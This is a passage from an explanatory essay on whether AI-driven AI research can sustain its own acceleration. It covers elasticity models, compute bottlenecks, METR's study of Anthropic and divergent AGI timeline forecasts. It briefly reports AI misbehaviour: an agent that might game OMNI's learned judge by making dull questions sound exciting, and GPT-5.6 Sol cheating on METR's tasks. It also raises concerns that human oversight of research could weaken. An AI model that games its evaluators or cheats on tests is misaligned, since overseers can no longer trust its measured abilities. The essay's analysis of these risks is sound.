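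interest = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

A learner that treats heads and tails as equally likely needs 1,000 bits to store a record of 1,000 coin tosses. If the coin strictly alternates and the learner discovers this, a rule of perhaps 20 bits reproduces the whole record, so the record's interest is 980 bits. A fair coin's record needs 1,000 bits before and after learning, so its interest is zero. A second record from the alternating coin also scores about zero, because the learner already knows the rule. The measure therefore scores both pure noise and familiar facts near zero, which a reward for novelty alone would not do.

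The formula is less useful for choosing research. The learner has to study the data before it can calculate the score, so a laboratory may have to pay for the experiment first. The formula also gives every bit equal weight, so a hidden pattern in a company's old parking records could score higher than a short result that changes how everyone trains models.

*OMNI* (2023), by Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues, instead uses a language model to choose among the tasks on which an agent is making progress. The model picks those that people would probably find interesting, based on what it has learned from human writing. Agents trained this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen by learning progress alone. This partly answers Clune's open question from 2019 about how to reward useful environments. But the method relies on a learned judge, so an agent that optimises against it may learn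 to make dull questions sound exciting.

#### Keeping people in the work

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster (2025) argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that researchers should build and test AI systems specifically for their ability to do research with people, rather than aim to remove people from the process. This collaboration would cover every stage, from finding problems to analysing results. They expect it to be faster than waiting for full autonomy, because people and AI systems have different strengths, and safer, because people can steer the research and understand its results.

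The shadow evaluations give some support to the claim about speed. A supervisor could have corrected many of the agents' worst decisions in minutes. Someone who checked in after five hours could have told the personas agent to try the other two methods, and the TabPFN agent to use real data before concluding anything. Nobody has yet run a version of the experiment in which an expert gives each agent perhaps half an hour of advice a day, but it would require few resources and resemble how laboratories use agents now.

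The safety argument depends on people continuing to understand the work. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing experiments themselves may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors, while agents produce more results than anyone can check. A laboratory could then have a person in charge of every project but little real oversight. Competition makes this worse, because a company whose agents wait for human approval may fall behind competitors that don't require it. Co-improvement is easiest to defend while human judgement improves the research, because companies then have a commercial reason to keep people involved. If agents' judgement becomes better than their supervisors', human involvement will slow the work, and companies will need another reason to keep it.

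## Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues turned this comparison into a condition that researchers could in principle check against data. Their model uses elasticities, which measure the percentage by which an output changes when one of its inputs rises by 1%.

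### The model in steps

A model of innovation published by the economist Charles Jones in 1995 can describe how algorithmic efficiency, A, grows without any help from AI. The amount that researchers add to A each month depends on how many of them there are and on the current level of A. Past progress may help them, because they have better tools, or hold them back, because earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas.

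If the elasticity of new progress to past progress is 0.4, the monthly addition to A rises by 32% when A doubles. But A is twice as large, so its monthly growth rate falls by about a third. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 18 and 28 months. Elasticities below 1 are normal. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, in which steady progress has required more and more research effort.

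AI adds another loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and the more capable model helps to find further improvements. The strength of this loop is the product of two elasticities, so acceleration sustains itself if

effect of past progress + (effect of capability on progress × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Here are two sets of invented values:

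0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9

0.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.1

The number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed in both cases. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go as follows:

| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no help from AI) | 18 months | 64 years | 122 years |
| 0.9 | 12.9 months | 24 months | 14 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
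| 1.1 | 11.2 months | 6 months | 7.5 years |

At 0.9, AI speeds up research enormously, but progress still slows. At 1.1, progress accelerates with no new people or chips. The acceleration would be hard to notice at first, because the second doubling takes only a few weeks less than the first, and any measure of AI progress has errors larger than that.

### Growth spurts

The elasticities can change. AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this unevenness can produce a burst of acceleration that ends on its own.

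Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each with its own efficiency, and that their compute costs add up. Overall efficiency is then given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If A1 and A2 both start at 1, A is 0.5. Suppose AI can improve only A2. A tenfold improvement raises A to 0.91, but another raises it only to 0.99, and A can never pass 1 because the first process has not improved. A 1% improvement in A2 raises A by 0.5% at the start, but by only 0.09% after the first tenfold improvement.

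A spurt can also end because an algorithm nears its natural limit. If a kernel already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, further improvements can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take longer to test. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini is an example of an easily verified improvement.

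The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. A model could therefore keep getting better at optimising code while improving slowly at less well-defined work, such as running a business. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow system might discover something that spreads the gains to other kinds of work, such as an algorithm that lets models learn from very few examples after deployment.

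### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Effort combines researchers, the compute they use for experiments and the compute that runs AI agents. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

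The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch's data suggest that tripling a model's training compute adds about 7 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, gaining one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency has grown only as fast as research effort, so progress will continue at the same pace only if each one-point gain raises research effort by about 15%.

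Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself but has been getting stronger.

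This calculation is useful, but its inputs are poor. The 9% comes from a survey in which people estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the answer was very likely too high. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model. Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent increase in the return. If most of the gain came with the last few points, the current return could be above 15% even though the average is 9%.

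The threshold is no more secure. It depends on two growth rates, and published estimates of the first range from about 2.5 times a year for pretraining at the largest scale to 10 times a year for the entire process of building a model. The second is partly a guess, because laboratories don't publish how they divide their research spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. Changing either rate moves the threshold a long way:

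| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

With the figures in the middle row, a return of 9% would already be enough to cross the threshold. The calibration therefore can't show which side AI research is on, only that it is close enough to the threshold for ordinary measurement errors to change the result.

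### A loop five to ten times too weak

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, is much more sceptical. He thinks the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas 15% is less than twice 9%.

Labour's limited share of research seems to explain part of the gap. The 4 in the survey is how many times more engineers got done, but research also needs compute, which doesn't become more plentiful when engineers work faster. Cunningham and colleagues make this point themselves and cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a third of research effort comes from people, making them 4 times as productive multiplies total effort by the cube root of 4, or 1.6. Over 16 points, that is 3% per point, about a fifth of what the loop needs. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the figure falls to 1.4%, about a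 tenth.

So Naam's range follows from the same model with assumptions that are at least as reasonable as those behind the 9%. The loop could still reach the threshold soon, because the benefit of more capable AI in this model grows with the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older studies that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI agents. If agents account for a tenth of research spending, a point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort. If they account for half, it adds 7.5% to 15%, and the loop could reach the threshold without AI becoming better at research than the formula assumes. No laboratory has published this share, although OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that it is changing quickly.

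Engineers' productivity may also have risen by more than sceptics allow. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. If research output rises by a third of a per cent for every 1% more code, for example, 8 times as much code doubles it. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when agents write so much of it. He presents the argument as his own opinion and says that some of his colleagues disagree.

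### Whether experiments will be the limit

Experimental compute, the computing power used to test research ideas, is the most disputed limit on the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than the final training of its released models. If AI provides the equivalent of a million extra researchers, they will have to share the same chips.

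How much this matters depends on whether researchers can replace compute, for example by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two inputs work only in fixed proportions and rises as one can more easily stand in for the other. Suppose that labour and compute start out equally important. The table shows what happens to research effort if labour increases and compute stays the same:

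| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could only double the pace of research. If it is above 1, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute.

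Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff, wages and compute at four leading laboratories. Their baseline model implied that the two are good substitutes. A second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, implied that they hardly substitute for each other at all. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

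The two models differ in what they count as compute. If a laboratory's compute and the size of its largest models both grow tenfold, it can run ten times as many experiments at the old size but no more full-size experiments than before. So the dispute is largely about whether small experiments are good enough. The tests of optimisers give some reason for doubt, since Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. But they also show that small experiments can identify improvements that persist at larger scale, even if they can't predict how large those improvements will be.

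Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) make the best-known case that software progress could accelerate without more hardware, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Once AI can do all the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. If doubling the research effort more than doubles algorithmic efficiency, each round takes less time than the last. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments, because a model of a given ability takes less compute to train. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising runs earlier and catch bugs before they waste a run.

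These savings are plausible, and agents already do some of this work. The argument is weaker if the most valuable ideas only show their worth at the largest scale. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that much past algorithmic progress was of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Automated researchers could then produce a large stock of excellent algorithms that nobody had enough compute to benefit from.

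Neither side has results from the experiment that would settle this, which would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their results. A shortage of experimental compute seems likely to weaken the loop, but there is much less reason to believe that it sets a hard limit as low as twofold.

### Delays in the loop

The growth model treats improvements as if they fed back at once, but in practice a better training method helps with research only after someone has built and deployed the next model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to a similar model. He borrows an idea from epidemiology, where a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. For AI research, the reproduction number is

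R = (share that survives × potential gain) / increase in difficulty

The potential gain is how much one more unit of capability could raise research productivity. Some of that gain never reaches the next model because reviewers reject a result, there is no compute to test it, or it doesn't work at full scale. The increase in difficulty is how much harder research gets with each additional unit of capability.

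Suppose a unit of capability could raise research productivity by 15% but would make further progress 10% harder. If 80% of the productivity gain is realized, R, the ratio of the realized gain to the added difficulty, is 1.2, and small improvements grow from one generation of models to the next. If only 60% is realized, R is 0.9 and they fade. Better checking or faster deployment could therefore raise R above 1 even if the models' own abilities stayed the same, and a backlog of unreviewed results could bring it back below 1.

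The delay limits how fast improvements can build up, although it doesn't affect whether R is above 1. If R is 1.2, an initial gain takes almost four generations to double. At six months per generation, that is nearly two years, however quickly the agents work in between. A laboratory can shorten this time only by releasing models to its researchers more often or by raising R.

In Burtsev's basic model, extra researchers and chips speed up progress without changing R, because they bring forward both the gains and the difficulties. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove self-amplification. A laboratory can also cross the threshold before anyone sees progress speed up.

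Burtsev shows that sharing results between laboratories also matters. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.8 on their own, and improvements at each one add another 0.3 at the other, then neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Secrecy between competitors therefore weakens the loop for the whole industry.

A period with R above 1 can also end. Burtsev assumes that research gets harder as an approach nears its limit, so R eventually falls unless someone finds a new approach. His numbers are illustrative, and the model doesn't predict when any of this will happen. It is most useful for separating the speed of progress from the strength of the feedback, because the best new data is about speed.

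### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

That data comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staff numbers and spending on agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

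The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

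Including unreleased models raised the estimate. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, three of which finished training between July and October. Outsiders who looked only at released models could have missed part of the change.

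The estimate also depends on choices made in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The evidence for acceleration is fairly convincing at Anthropic but much less clear for the industry as a whole.

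#### How much of it is due to AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement, since nobody can observe Anthropic without Claude. METR confidently rules out one alternative explanation, that training compute started to grow faster. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 but have mattered less since.

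Earlier bursts of progress have had other plausible explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. This new technique could have produced the same curve without AI helping with the research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several causes for another burst, including that Mythos was a much larger model, perhaps five times larger judging by its price. That would bring future progress forward without making later progress faster. He thought this more plausible than a feedback loop, although he could not rule out a loop. METR had far better data and studied a longer period, so its finding should count for more, but it still has to separate causes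 that all changed at about the same time.

Statements from employees support METR's conclusion only weakly. In informal polls on Slack, people who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and an individual's speed doesn't translate directly into the company's. Employees could be 12 times as productive without the company progressing 12 times as fast if most of their extra work is not what limits progress. Employees also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there are signs that work done entirely by AI will soon play a larger role.

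#### Bottlenecks and redactions

METR considered algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data, and found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. If this is right, it counts against the view that experimental compute will soon stop the loop. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in the result. METR also asked only whether progress could continue, which requires less than continued acceleration.

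Readers can't check most of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. It also says that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together, so the redactions don't conceal a simple proof in either direction.

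Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Burtsev's model gives some support to the second reason, because sharing improvements strengthens the loop across the industry. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said many of its conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

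An independent analysis would be more valuable, partly because Anthropic's published account has already been inaccurate once. METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

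#### Replies to the study

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the findings unsurprising and criticizes people who were surprised, including METR's own team. He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR, speaking for herself, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Several people also brought their forecasts forward.

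Mowshowitz reads the study as evidence that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and says there are no clear bottlenecks. His timeline relies on what he calls a naive extrapolation, and his claim about bottlenecks goes further than METR does, since METR allows that it may be missing important ones. He argues more convincingly that the unpublished evidence probably makes METR's case stronger than the published part suggests, because METR formed its view after seeing all of it. That is a reason to give weight to METR's judgement that progress has doubled in speed, but it helps less in predicting what happens next, which METR says it is unsure about.

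METR also lists ways its estimate could be wrong. AECI measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress in other kinds of work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal rate look like an acceleration. The estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress further. Better benchmarks may not resolve this soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication from November, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

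### Why a doubled rate is not enough

Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it continues without growth in outside inputs, and Anthropic's inputs kept growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute growing at its usual rate can still account for a lot of progress.

The figures in the growth model give a rough idea of how much progress comes from compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it adds about 7 ECI points a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year, which adds 9 to 10 points. More than half of the progress would then have come from more hardware. These are industry figures and may not fit Anthropic well. If they do, METR's result is more impressive in one respect, because the contribution from better algorithms and data would have to roughly triple to make total progress 1.9 times as fast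 with no change in the contribution from compute.

Even a tripling could fade. In the model with an elasticity of 0.4 and no feedback from AI, if a new tool doubled everyone's output once and then never improved, growth in efficiency would immediately double. It would then fall as ideas got harder to find, returning to its original rate by the time algorithms were 3.2 times as efficient. At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, that could take less than a year. This is too pessimistic as a forecast because Anthropic's models do keep improving, but it shows that speed can double even when the loop is well below the threshold.

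METR's measurement can't distinguish the two cases, because it compares average growth before and after October 2025. A single jump that autumn followed by steady growth would give about the same 1.9 as growth that rose month after month. Only the second pattern would suggest that the loop is strengthening itself, and only if it remained after subtracting the effects of new staff, new chips and more spending on agents. A year of data, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is too little to separate out those effects.

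The requirement to hold outside inputs fixed may also be too strict for predicting what will happen. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in a fuller version of their condition. With the earlier values of 0.4, 0.5 and 1, the software loop contributes 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or 0.83, which is below 1. If the economic loops contribute another 0.2, the total is 1.03 and progress accelerates.

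An acceleration that depended on adding computing power would be slower than one that ran on software alone, because a company has to raise money, obtain chips and find electricity before each new round. It would also be easier for outsiders to see and for governments to interrupt. Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Outsiders would have far less warning of a software-only loop. The evidence from Anthropic is not yet good enough to tell how much of the recent acceleration came from software and how much from added computing power.

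## Why forecasts of when it will happen differ so widely

METR's study of Anthropic moved some forecasts by years within a week. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date of around 2030 for an AI that could take over AI research. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Lifland's median is now 2027, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's reasons. In October, Jack Clark had already changed his most likely year for full recursive self-improvement, according to *2027*, a post on the blog The Random Archivist.

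Much later dates come from four other sources. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) polls a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). AI Impacts surveys machine-learning researchers. The fourth is Karpathy's estimate from October 2025, which Twyman recalls in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*

| Source | Target | Conditions | Method | Made | Date |
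|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | AI that replaces a company's human AI researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Extrapolations, a growth model and judgement | November 2026 | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | The same | The same | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Jack Clark | Full recursive self-improvement | – | Judgement | October 2026 | Most likely 2027 |
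| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Human supervision | Company goal | Restated September 2026 | March 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | – | About 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | – | About 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Karpathy | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | – | Judgement | October 2025 | About a decade away |
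| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Science continues without major disruption | Survey of 2,778 researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| FRI | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | Survey | April–May 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

OpenAI's date is a goal rather than a prediction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company might completely fail to meet the goal, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

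### Different events under similar names

The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. AI Impacts' respondents put the arrival of machines that beat people at every task at 2047, but the median answer to a question about when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. Metaculus users' forecasts for two kinds of general AI are four years apart, partly because the later target includes a physical test, assembling a model car.

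Which of two forecasters has the shorter timeline can depend on the milestone. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster gave an earlier date than Lifland for automated coding but a later one for AI that beats top experts at everything. The forecaster added that these views were not very stable.

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up the most likely year with the median, the year by which the total probability reaches 50%. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI taking over its own development in 2027. According to a note later added to its website, 2027 was the most likely single year, and the forecasters' medians were somewhat later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. In the podcast interview *Eli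 Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland adds that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing.

The FRI panel's median date of 2050 needs a different correction, because it assumes that AGI will exist before 2100. The panel gave that a median chance of 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert gives AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

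That figure allows a comparison of two forecasts of nearly the same thing. AI Futures gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a target at least as hard as FRI's. FRI's experts give their target a similar chance by a date more than twenty years later. Part of the gap arises because FRI polled its panel before METR's study. But The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that at the end of 2025, when AI Futures was much less alarmed, it already expected superintelligence by 2034. Different targets explain why a table of forecasts looks so chaotic, but the two groups still disagree by well over a decade about similar targets.

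### The yardstick

Many forecasts of short timelines extrapolate METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures task length by how long skilled people take, using a set of mostly software tasks. It evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 89 days based on data since 2024 and about 196 days based on data since 2019.

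The number of doublings needed is log2(target / 16), which gives these waiting times:

| Target | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.4 | 300 days, early 2027 | 660 days, early 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.0 | 620 days, late 2027 | 1,370 days, end of 2029 |

Both rates come from the same chart, yet the choice between them moves the year-long horizon by two years.

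The starting point is also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June 2026, METR gave estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which equals more than a year of progress at the faster rate and about two and a half years at the slower one.

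*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) answers complaints about noise well by pointing out that, with growth this steep, even a tenfold measurement error moves an arrival date by only about two years. If horizons doubled every 89 days, it would move the date by ten months. But this holds only if the error stays the same size, and the error will grow every month if horizons on real work grow more slowly than horizons on the test.

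The test may not resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a program scores every task, that no task involves working with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and biased to show reliably how long the tasks take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) argues that the trend provides little evidence about AGI and, if anything, counts against the most aggressive forecasts.

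The measured time horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50% success leaves out reliability, which he considers these systems' main weakness.

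#### Horizons on real research

Companies have begun to publish results for their own work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses them to calculate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR-style horizon are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

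OpenAI's own summary of its data gives a more favourable impression:

| Human time for the task | Agents' success in March 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The task length they could handle at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is in line with METR's long-run trend and possibly faster. This is compatible with Naam's result, because agents can learn to finish some long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. Success also varied with the kind of task, as agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

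*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it estimates that they are two or three times shorter than METR's, and that gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's test might therefore have a horizon of 320 hours on the easily checked tasks and 5 to 8 hours on the company tasks. Redwood's estimate is for 50% success and Naam's is for 80%, which probably explains much of the difference between Redwood's threefold gap and Naam's 33-fold gap.

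METR has also tried a measure based on money, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and a person get the same improvement for the same cost. The test was a public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which people had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. People spent about $2,500 for each further 1%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Six models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1.5%. In OpenAI's test of a similar job, GPT-6.2 Astra cut training time by 43%, The Random Archivist reports. Astra is a newer model, but the two tests also had different starting points, and forecasters who extrapolate from one result will get a very different date from those who use the other.

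### How strong the feedback is

Forecasters also make different assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own development, the quantity that the elasticity condition tries to capture. Suppose progress now runs at 1.9 times its old pace, and a target lies some number of years away at that old pace. The table gives the years until it arrives under four invented assumptions:

| What happens to the pace | 2 years away | 6 years away | 20 years away |
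|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old pace now | 2.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Stays at 1.9 for a year, then returns to the old pace | 1.1 | 5.1 | 19.1 |
| Stays at 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| Starts at 1.9 and doubles every year | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

The strength of the self-improvement loop has little effect on the forecast for a close target, as long as the current pace lasts a year, but for a distant target it can change the forecast from 3 years to 19.

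This helps to explain why AI Futures is more confident about automated AI research than about what follows it. One of its methods extends the recent trend in research judgement without further acceleration and still gives July or September 2027. The loop matters much more for reaching superintelligence. A simple model by Tom Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress can accelerate on its own.

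Someone who thinks current systems are far from replacing researchers has to assume a stronger self-improvement loop to predict the same date as someone who thinks they are close. Two forecasters could therefore agree about everything METR measured and still predict dates a decade apart.

### How many ideas are missing

An extrapolation assumes that more of the same kind of progress will reach the target. Many people with long timelines think something is missing, such as continual learning, and that improvement elsewhere won't make up for it, however large.

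The number of missing ideas has a large effect on the date. Suppose researchers work on all of them at once, and each has a fixed chance per year of being solved. The median wait until the last one falls is:

| Missing ideas | 20% chance a year each | 10% chance a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No wait | No wait |
| 1 | 3.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 7.1 years | 15 years |

Past trends give little help in choosing between forecasts. A missing ability can appear suddenly, as general learning did in Kirsch and colleagues' transformers, so slow progress up to now doesn't prove that the ability is far away. A single obstacle can also persist while every benchmark improves. In that case, the length of tasks that AI can complete would keep doubling until the tasks began to require the missing ability.

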